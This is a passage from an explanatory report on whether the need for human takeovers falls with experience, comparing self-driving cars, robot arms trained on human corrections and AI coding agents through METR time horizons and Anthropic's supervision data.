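Extra training on ordinary scenes made the network slightly worse in dangerous ones. Simulated replays made it much safer, but partly because it made less progress, and a car that avoids collisions by hanging back would annoy other drivers. Practice with varied traffic cut failures by 58% without reducing progress.

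The method still depends on ordinary driving to find the failures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't discover a kind of danger nobody has recorded. Simulated data also has limits. *SimScale* (2025) added increasing amounts of simulated data to a fixed set of real recordings. With one way of generating that data, it often found diminishing returns. Performance could even get worse as visual flaws in the simulated scenes accumulated.

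Takeovers are another source of informative examples, but drivers often intervene late or unnecessarily. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from cars in three Chinese cities. The original network got through 70.9% of 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. Training it to copy what the drivers had done raised this to 75.3%, but made it slightly worse at handling cars that cut in. The researchers then generated alternatives, including versions of the driver's correction that began up to 2.5 seconds earlier, and trained a second network to pick the best one. This raised the success rate to 81.6%.

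Both versions learned from the same takeovers with the same training budget, yet one gained more than twice as much as the other. A company can evidently get much more out of its existing experience by using it better. (The other traffic in the test followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so some of the results might differ with drivers who react.)

### The missing experiment on real roads

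None of these studies shows that more hours of training data lead to fewer takeovers on real roads when the model size, sensors and routes stay the same. Two of them did involve running the software in a real car.

Huang and colleagues let an 8-million-parameter version of DriveGPT drive a car in dense city traffic, where it steered around two double-parked vehicles and returned to its lane. This shows that the network can run fast enough on a car's computer and handle a difficult scene. But they didn't report how many times a human took over, and they didn't test a version trained on less data on the road for comparison.

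Li and colleagues applied their method, which has a driving system practise on failures, to a Huawei system that had already trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. They tested it on about 200 km of roads in Shanghai. The improved version needed no takeovers, and the original needed one, after it failed to slow down for a merging car. If both versions had the same takeover rate, the original would have the only takeover half the time. By the rule of three, the improved version could still need one takeover every 67 km. The simulator results are stronger evidence, since the improved version had 45.5% fewer collisions when other cars cut in. Because both versions started from the same 80,000 hours, even a much longer road test would have measured the effect of practising on failures rather than the effect of more driving.

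*ChairNav* (2026) compares takeovers per hour for a self-driving wheelchair at two stages of training, on the same two routes, 1.6 and 2.8 km long. The user corrects the wheelchair with a spring-loaded joystick, so one correction can look like several takeovers, and the researchers merge any that are less than two seconds apart. A car company could run the same comparison with two versions of its software trained on different amounts of data, ideally without telling the safety drivers which one they were supervising.

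The smaller the effect, the farther the cars would have to drive to detect it. Suppose the version with less data needs one takeover every 200 km, as Huawei's original version did in its short test. If the extra data halves that rate, driving about 9,000 km with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If ten times the data cuts takeovers by only 21%, as it would with an exponent of 0.1, each version would need about 67,000 km.

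The test would take longer with better software, because disengagements would be rarer. At Waymo's 2025 rate in California of one disengagement per 19,234 miles, detecting a halving of the rate would take about 870,000 miles with each version. That is roughly half of what Waymo's test cars drove in the state that year. Waymo would also have to leave both versions unchanged throughout the test.

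## Robot arms trained on human corrections

Experiments with robot arms can isolate the effect of practice better than the available data on self-driving cars. A person watches an arm practise a task and takes over when it goes wrong, and the software trains on the corrections. The arm, cameras and workbench stay the same throughout, so if takeovers fall over an afternoon, practice is the most likely cause.

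### Why copying demonstrations fails

The simplest way to train a robot arm is imitation. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control, usually dozens of times, and a neural network learns to predict the person's next movement from the camera images. But small errors build up, as they did in the closed-loop driving tests, because each one takes the arm further from the situations in the training data.

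Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the network errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert met. Then

network's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra cost.

A network with a 1% chance of error at each step might recover immediately from its first error. In the worst case, that error leads it into unfamiliar situations, where it gets every later step wrong too.

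| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |

(The growth without recovery slows on long tasks because a task can't have more wrong steps than steps.)

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a network on the expert's demonstrations.
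2. Let the network act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of them with the right action.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and repeat.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting networks satisfies

network's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε + a constant

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost now grows in proportion to the length of the task. If each error in the example costs five steps, a 100-step task has about five bad steps instead of 37.

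The guarantee requires an expert who labels the situations the network gets into and can recover from the network's errors within a few steps. Otherwise u can grow with T, and the advantage disappears. The error rate ε is now that of the best available network on all the collected data, which may be harder to imitate than the demonstrations alone. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, a learning method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and unlimited practice runs in each round. With limited runs, the guarantee requires more rounds.

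Labelling every moment of a robot's movement is impractical, so many teams use a variant called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). A person takes over only when something looks wrong, and the network learns to copy the correction.

### From frequent takeovers to none

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines such corrections with trial and error. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and an image classifier that recognises when the task is finished. The arm then practises, earning a reward only when it finishes the task, and an operator can take over with a 3D mouse at any moment. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections.

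The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger on some of the tasks. Both had the same number of practice runs and roughly the same number of corrections.

| Task | Hours of training | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Fit the top of an IKEA shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% |
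| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

The team measured the intervention rate as the share of time steps under human control, averaged over 20 runs. With HIL-SERL, the rate fell to zero on the tasks they plotted, and the corrections became shorter. The rate did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger. Practice with a person correcting the arm was therefore not enough to guarantee less need for help. It also mattered whether the software could learn from the results of its own attempts.

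The corrections helped too. When the researchers replaced them with about ten times as many demonstrations, the success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. But the arm learned to flip an object in a pan without any corrections.

### How the operator affects the count

The HIL-SERL operators deliberately stepped in often at first and less as the arm improved. The drop in interventions therefore partly reflects their teaching plan. The final tests are better evidence that the arm no longer needed help, because they measured success directly.

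Other teams found that the timing of help affects learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a written procedure for operators. After a severe deviation, operators let the arm keep trying until time runs out, and after five failed runs in a row, they demonstrate the whole task. An operator following this procedure will record fewer takeovers than one who rescues the arm each time, even if their arms are equally capable.

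Human corrections are also imperfect. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, which suggests that takeovers happen when the robot is having real difficulty. But the researchers estimated that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

A later comparison in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that robots needed much more help during training. Across five tasks, HIL-SERL had an average human intervention rate of 54% and a success rate of 84%. The intervention rate for folding a towel was 77%. These averages include early training runs, so they are consistent with interventions falling to zero by the end, but they show how much human work can be needed before then.

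Lin and colleagues then cut the human rate to 0.77% and raised success to 90%. Their software learned when to hand control to one of two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other runs a task-specific program built from simple movements. The arm still received help in training, but most of it came from software that people had prepared in advance. Some of the fall in human takeovers therefore came from replacing human help with software help, rather than from the arm learning to need less help.

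### Longer tasks and larger fleets

HIL-SERL trained a separate network for each short task. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, started with a general model that turns images and written instructions into movements. A second network estimated how close each attempt was to success. The main model then trained on all the data, good and bad, with labels marking which actions had improved the robot's chances of success. Human corrections were always labeled as improvements.

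The robot arms trained to assemble cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with corrections. Boxes finished per hour dipped after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting rate after the second. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised output by 50%. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method roughly halved failures.

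These results support learning from experience, but they don't show how the need for intervention changed as the robots gained it. The researchers fixed the number of corrected attempts in advance, so that number doesn't measure how much help the robots needed. Physical Intelligence also explains that corrections alone reach a limit because people can fix obvious mistakes but struggle to teach speed and consistency or to choose the right moment to intervene.

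Results in 2026 were stronger. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training on each of five tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one model on 16 robots doing eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. Four hours of shared practice, about 60 robot-hours, raised its average score from 0.88 to 0.95. (The often-quoted starting score of 0.76 belongs to a model trained only on demonstrations, so that comparison also includes gains from older data.)

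The largest experiment, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 robots. Average success on five tasks was 36.3% after training on demonstrations and 81.0% after HG-DAgger. The robots then practised without further corrections. When one failed, the software searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained more heavily on those. Success rose to 97.3%, about 17 percentage points higher than when people operated the same robots remotely. The tests used two robots that had supplied no training data, and nobody intervened.

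The researchers also varied the size of the fleet while keeping practice time per robot fixed. On a phone-packing task, success rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. Failures fell eightfold as experience grew sixfold, an experience exponent of about 1.2. That is far larger than the exponents in the driving-data experiments, but the estimate rests on only two failures in 120 attempts with the larger fleet. The added robots also brought more variety, not just more hours.

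People still had to reset the scene, judge each attempt and repair hardware. *HELP* (2026) treats this labour as a central bottleneck and divides it between two operators for twelve robots. One takes over remotely, and the other monitors and resets the robots on site. An intervention rate doesn't include the on-site operator's work, much as a takeover count doesn't include the work of a robotaxi company's roadside crew.

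### Interventions in a laundromat and a warehouse

A comparison in a working laundromat is the closest match to the missing road test. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Weave Robotics, whose remote staff step in when its laundry-folding robots struggle. Weave compared two versions of the same model, one with Weave's own data in its initial training and one without. The added data halved interventions per load. This is direct evidence that relevant experience can reduce the need for human help in real work, though the account doesn't give the number of loads, and both companies have an interest in the result.

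The same page describes a warehouse robot from another company, Ultra, that packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One published shift can't show whether the robot needs less help over time, and Ultra still relies on remote staff to correct mistakes.

### Why help falls faster than on the road

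Robot arms fail often at first, so an hour of practice reveals many faults. An arm that attempts a short task every 15 seconds makes 240 attempts an hour, so an error that occurs once in 50 attempts will appear about five times. Engineers can then reset the same scene and see whether the next version does better. A car, however, may drive for months before it encounters the same awkward junction in the same traffic.

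Even the best arms still fail often enough that their faults are easy to find. Two failures in 120 phone-packing attempts of two to three minutes each amount to about one failure every two and a half hours. Waymo's 2025 test rate of one disengagement per 19,234 miles is about one every 770 hours at 25 miles per hour. A packing failure and a disengagement aren't equivalent, but the gap suggests that the arms' rapid improvement is a poor guide to how fast an already reliable car will improve.

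A clear measure of success also speeds up learning. Software can check after every attempt whether a robot arm has put a memory card in its slot. Checking whether a car arrived without crashing provides much less information, because almost every trip passes, including many with poor driving. The best evidence that a clear measure helps is the comparison between HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, which used similar amounts of human help and differed mainly in whether they learned from results.

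That kind of learning is practical for robot arms because their mistakes do little harm. An operator can let an arm fumble with a plug until time runs out, but a safety driver can't let a car drift towards a cyclist to see if it recovers. An arm's mistakes are also easier for the expert to recover from, as DAgger's guarantee requires. A person can pick up a dropped cable but can't undo a collision, so the guarantee is weakest for the most serious driving errors.

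The narrow tasks probably matter as much as any of these conditions, because they limit how many situations the arm has to learn. No study here varied them one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

### When the robot, objects or room change

HIL-SERL's arms handled some unexpected disturbances. They inserted a memory card while someone moved the motherboard, and picked up a part again after someone forced the gripper open. But Luo and colleagues did not vary the scenes extensively or test the arms in unstructured settings, and each new task required training from scratch. Their results therefore don't show that an arm that needs no interventions on one workbench would need none on another.

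In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on corrections from a single robot sometimes made the model perform worse than before on other robots of the same design. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Collecting corrections on more robots helped at first, but the gains then levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third. Practice without corrections also needed enough robots to be useful, and with only eight it worsened performance on two of the tasks.

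Broader training can carry over to new places. Physical Intelligence's robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. But varied laundry was the only task group in that study with a final success rate below about 90%, even though the researchers had trained the robot on 11 types of clothing.

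## Comparing driving with AI agents that work on computers

AI agents are language models with tools that let them run code, edit files or operate websites. To judge whether self-driving is a good guide to how quickly these agents will need less human help, researchers have to measure both on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to do this in July 2025 in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compared nine benchmarks. It found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every 2 to 6 months in software and reasoning, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's FSD.

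### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in much less time. METR assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, following a logistic curve:

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h / t)

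Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how strongly length affects the odds of failure. In METR's original software tests, β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. For benchmarks with only a published overall score, METR assumed this same β and found the horizon that would produce that score.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
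|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | see the calculation below | about 20 months |

Software horizons have since grown faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the set of software tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. For the period since 2024, the estimated doubling time was 89 days. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of 1.5.

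In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by early March METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks hard enough for such a model. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

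The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

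A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that software tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Comparing doubling times between software and driving assumes that each doubling represents the same amount of progress, which isn't quite true even within software.

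### Turning takeovers into a time horizon

Driving isn't divided into tasks that end in success or failure, so METR treated an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between disengagements from the owners' log, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.

Suppose a car disengages once per 250 city miles and once per 1,000 highway miles. If it drives equal miles of each, it averages one disengagement per 400 miles. If a city mile takes two minutes and a highway mile takes one, its average speed is 40 mph, so it averages one disengagement per 10 hours of driving.

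If the car is equally likely to fail at every moment, its chance of driving for a time t without a disengagement is

P(t) = e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean time between failures, here 10 hours. Setting P(t) to 0.5 gives t = m × ln 2, or about 6.9 hours. For a 99% chance of success, t = −m × ln 0.99, which is about 6 minutes. The last column below shows a software agent with the same 50% horizon and METR's average β of 0.6.

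| Required chance of success | Car's horizon | Distance | Software agent's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 hours | 277 miles | 6.9 hours |
| 80% | 2.2 hours | 89 miles | 1.4 hours |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 4 miles | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 36 seconds | 0.4 miles | 9 seconds |

The bottom two figures for the agent come from extending the curve well beyond what METR has tested. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

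Whether a 6.9-hour horizon is useful depends on how serious a failure is. A programmer can give an agent a seven-hour job, discard the result if it fails, and still benefit overall. A car with the same horizon is fairly convenient if an attentive driver takes over about once in 10 hours. Without an attentive driver, it would strand or endanger somebody several times a week if it drove four or five hours a day.

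A slow doubling time also matters more when the required reliability is higher. Getting from 400 miles to the 700,000-mile threshold based on human drivers' collisions takes 10.8 doublings. That would take about 18 years at one doubling every 20 months, or just under four years at the pace seen on software tasks since 2023.

### What METR's driving figure leaves out

METR warned that its driving data came from volunteers, who may use FSD only in conditions they know it can handle. It considered the absence of Waymo a bigger problem, because Waymo was probably far ahead but did not publish the data METR needed.

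Including Waymo would change the comparison greatly. At 40 mph, Waymo's 2025 California rate of one disengagement per 19,234 miles corresponds to about 480 hours between disengagements and a 50% horizon of about two weeks. This figure is only a rough guide because Waymo's drivers, cars and reporting rules differed from those behind the Tesla owners' data. But it suggests that driving systems were ahead of software agents in 2025 and improving more slowly, which may be because a system that rarely fails has fewer easy faults left to fix.

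Tesla's trend may also have sped up. In the owners' log, miles per critical disengagement doubled about every 12 months between mid-2022 and June 2026, and faster toward the end. METR used disengagements in general, not only critical ones, so the two doubling times aren't directly comparable, but METR's estimate of 20 months could easily be out of date.

An hour of driving is also a different kind of task from an hour of programming. METR requires each of its software tasks to be a coherent piece of work, and it describes solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A seven-hour drive is probably closer to a long series of short tasks, since the seventh hour is usually no harder than the first. In a long programming job, an early decision can cause trouble hours later, and the agent has to keep track of what it has tried. So the driving horizon mostly measures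 how rarely the car makes a mistake, while the software horizon also measures how difficult a problem the agent can solve.

The data also differ in source, since driving was the only field in which METR used results from everyday use. The other fields' data came from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work because they are cheap to run and score and therefore convenient for training. Part of the gap between 4 months and 20 months may therefore reflect the difference between benchmarks and real work.

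Some evidence for this comes from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

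### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks AI agents will follow a path similar to that of self-driving cars. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy recalled taking a flawless demonstration ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and assuming that the technology was nearly finished.

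Karpathy calls what came next a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability. Reaching 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% adds one nine each time, and every nine takes about the same amount of work. Products whose failures are serious need many nines, so turning an impressive demonstration into a finished product takes a lot of work. Karpathy argued that important software also needs many nines, since one security hole can expose the personal data of millions of people.

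If each additional nine of reliability takes the same time, errors fall tenfold at regular intervals, which is an exponential trend with a constant doubling time, similar to METR's. A tenfold improvement equals 3.3 doublings, so a nine takes about five and a half years at Tesla's 20-month doubling time and about 14 months at the software figure of 131 days. Karpathy estimated from memory that Tesla went through two or three nines in five years, which would put the doubling time at six to nine months.

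A power law in cumulative miles implies slower progress. With an experience exponent of 0.5, each additional nine of reliability would take 100 times the miles driven so far. The dispute about agents is therefore mostly about how long each nine takes and how many nines a job requires, and both could differ considerably between software and cars.

Karpathy's last point was that driverless car companies still depend on people, but have moved them from the car to remote operations centres. He said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo, but the companies' answers to Senator Markey support the general point. Companies could likewise advertise AI agents as autonomous while staff elsewhere check or correct their work.

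Patel objected that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. But Patel conceded that an agent writes code so fast that it would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. Karpathy replied that software is in some ways the harder problem, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do. Patel also suggested that current models already have much of the common sense that self-driving engineers had to build from scratch, so moving an agent into a new field might be more like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because language models still have many gaps.

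Karpathy conceded more on cost. Running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car, and he agreed that digital work is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". This considerably weakens the analogy with driving for agents that work only on computers.

### Retrying, checking and undoing

An agent can often try again, which a car halfway through a junction can't. If each attempt succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, seven attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Retrying could therefore make a mediocre agent reliable without improving the model.

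In practice, attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited retries, it would therefore complete only about two thirds of these tasks.

A person or a test must also identify the successful attempt. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and a test accepts every correct answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until an answer passes, one in 11 accepted answers will still be wrong. Reducing that share requires a better test rather than more attempts. Checking is easier with software because engineers can run a program and see whether it works.

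Engineers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system where mistakes do no outside damage. Many ordinary actions are easy to undo as well. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of agents' actions. But that is about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly one million, and a few of them could do serious damage.

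The biggest difference is what counts as experience. Self-driving companies train new software on their cars' failures, but METR's software trend plots finished models by release date and doesn't measure how many hours people had used each one. Karpathy noted that a deployed agent doesn't normally remember what its users teach it. Companies may use records of these interactions to train later models, but METR's trend can't show how much that helps.

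The February 2026 post *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning on practice tasks, and predicts that growth will slow once this practice takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If that's right, agents improve through experience, but mostly through practice before release, much as robot arms do in the laboratory. The rapid growth of time horizons on software tasks would then be poor evidence that deployed agents will need less help because people use them more.

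### What interruptions show about trust and ability

The best public data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it requires a user's approval before each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Users can also interrupt it while it works. Anthropic compared users by how many sessions they had completed:

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
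|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often, so whether human help falls or rises with experience depends on whether researchers count approvals or interruptions.

In a session of four turns with ten actions each, which is close to the average in Anthropic's later data, new users would average 32 approvals and 0.2 interruptions, while experienced users would average about 24 approvals and 0.36 interruptions. This assumes that every action needs approval unless the user has turned on automatic approval. Human involvement therefore falls by a quarter if measured by approvals but rises by 80% if measured by interruptions.

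The trend can also depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action, just as takeovers per mile can differ from takeovers per trip. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one prompt led to about 5 actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If experienced users' turns are longer by the same ratio, interruptions per 100 actions would fall from 1 to 0.75. Expertise in a subject isn't the same as time spent with the tool, so this shows only that the trend could reverse when interruptions are counted per action.

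Many interruptions of Claude Code are unrelated to failures. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions resemble a driverless car's requests for remote assistance, but a count of interruptions doesn't include them.

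None of this shows that Claude Code became more capable as its users gained experience, because a beginner and a veteran can use the same model on any given day. Anthropic compared people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions, just as frustrated FSD owners stop logging their drives. Newer models released during those months could also explain some of the difference.

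Anthropic found another sign that trust and ability can change separately. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without the jumps that new models should have produced if ability were the only cause. Anthropic attributes the growth to users gradually letting existing models do more of what they could already do. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled.

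People don't necessarily supervise AI agents more closely on harder work. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If greater reliability explained the difference, people would be less involved in the simpler tasks.

High approval rates are just as ambiguous. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code. A careful reviewer would approve 93% of requests if 7% were bad, but someone clicking through without reading might approve just as many. A company could tell the two apart by inserting some harmless but clearly wrong requests and measuring how often users reject them.

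Anthropic's records of its own staff are more useful because they track both human interventions and results. From August to December 2025, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If employees had intervened less only because they had become careless, the success rate should not have risen. This is reasonably good evidence that the agent needed less help for the same work, though Claude itself judged how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded. It doesn't show that the agent needed less help because of its experience in deployment, since Anthropic released new models in those months and its staff had time to learn to give better instructions.

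Fewer interventions can also mean that people help at a different point. In about 400,000 agent sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, according to Anthropic. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly reports that the company's agents were succeeding more often at harder tasks, while people still set research priorities and judged the results. An agent's user may provide much of the necessary help in the first prompt, whereas a driver contributes little more than a destination before a trip.

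### When a falling need for help should carry over

The number of failures that developers can learn from each week is roughly

tasks per week × failure rate × share of failures that somebody notices

An agent that does 10,000 tasks a week, fails at 5% of them and has 80% of its failures noticed provides 400 failures a week to learn from. An agent that does 100 tasks a week, fails at 0.1% of them and has half its failures noticed provides one every 20 weeks on average. Frequent feedback is therefore the first condition for a trend to carry over from one field to another, and it gets harder to meet as a system improves because there are fewer failures to notice.

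The tasks must also be fairly stable, because the examples are useful only if future tasks resemble past ones. Waymo's disengagement rate worsened when it introduced a new car and moved into San Francisco. Users of AI agents can cause a similar change by assigning harder tasks. In METR's formula, success depends on the ratio of the agent's horizon to the task's length, so if the horizon doubles and users assign tasks twice as long, the agent will fail as often as before. This may already be happening to some extent, since Anthropic estimates that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% in seven months.

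Failures must also be visible, because an unnoticed error goes unfixed and makes the recorded need for help lower than the real need. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Automatic tests evidently miss faults that matter to the people who would use the work.

Finally, the mistakes have to do little harm, as is usually the case for a robot arm on a workbench but not for a car in traffic. An agent's mistakes usually do little harm in a sandbox, but they can do serious harm if the agent has access to a company's customer records.

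The table applies these conditions to four kinds of work:

| Work | Frequent feedback | Stable tasks | Visible failures | Affordable mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm on one workbench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Driverless car | Less as failures get rarer | Within familiar areas | Crashes are, but much poor driving isn't | No |
| Agent repairing code in a sandbox | Yes | Until users assign harder work | Mostly, with good tests | Yes |
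| Agent choosing research directions | Slow | No | Often only much later | Sometimes |

Recent results from AI research fit this pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential in some abilities but that models were weaker on tasks requiring judgement. Models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

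OpenAI's agents also performed unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Software usually provides quick feedback, so the conditions above don't fully explain that failure rate. Task difficulty also matters, so an agent can need help with most of its hardest tasks even where conditions favour learning.
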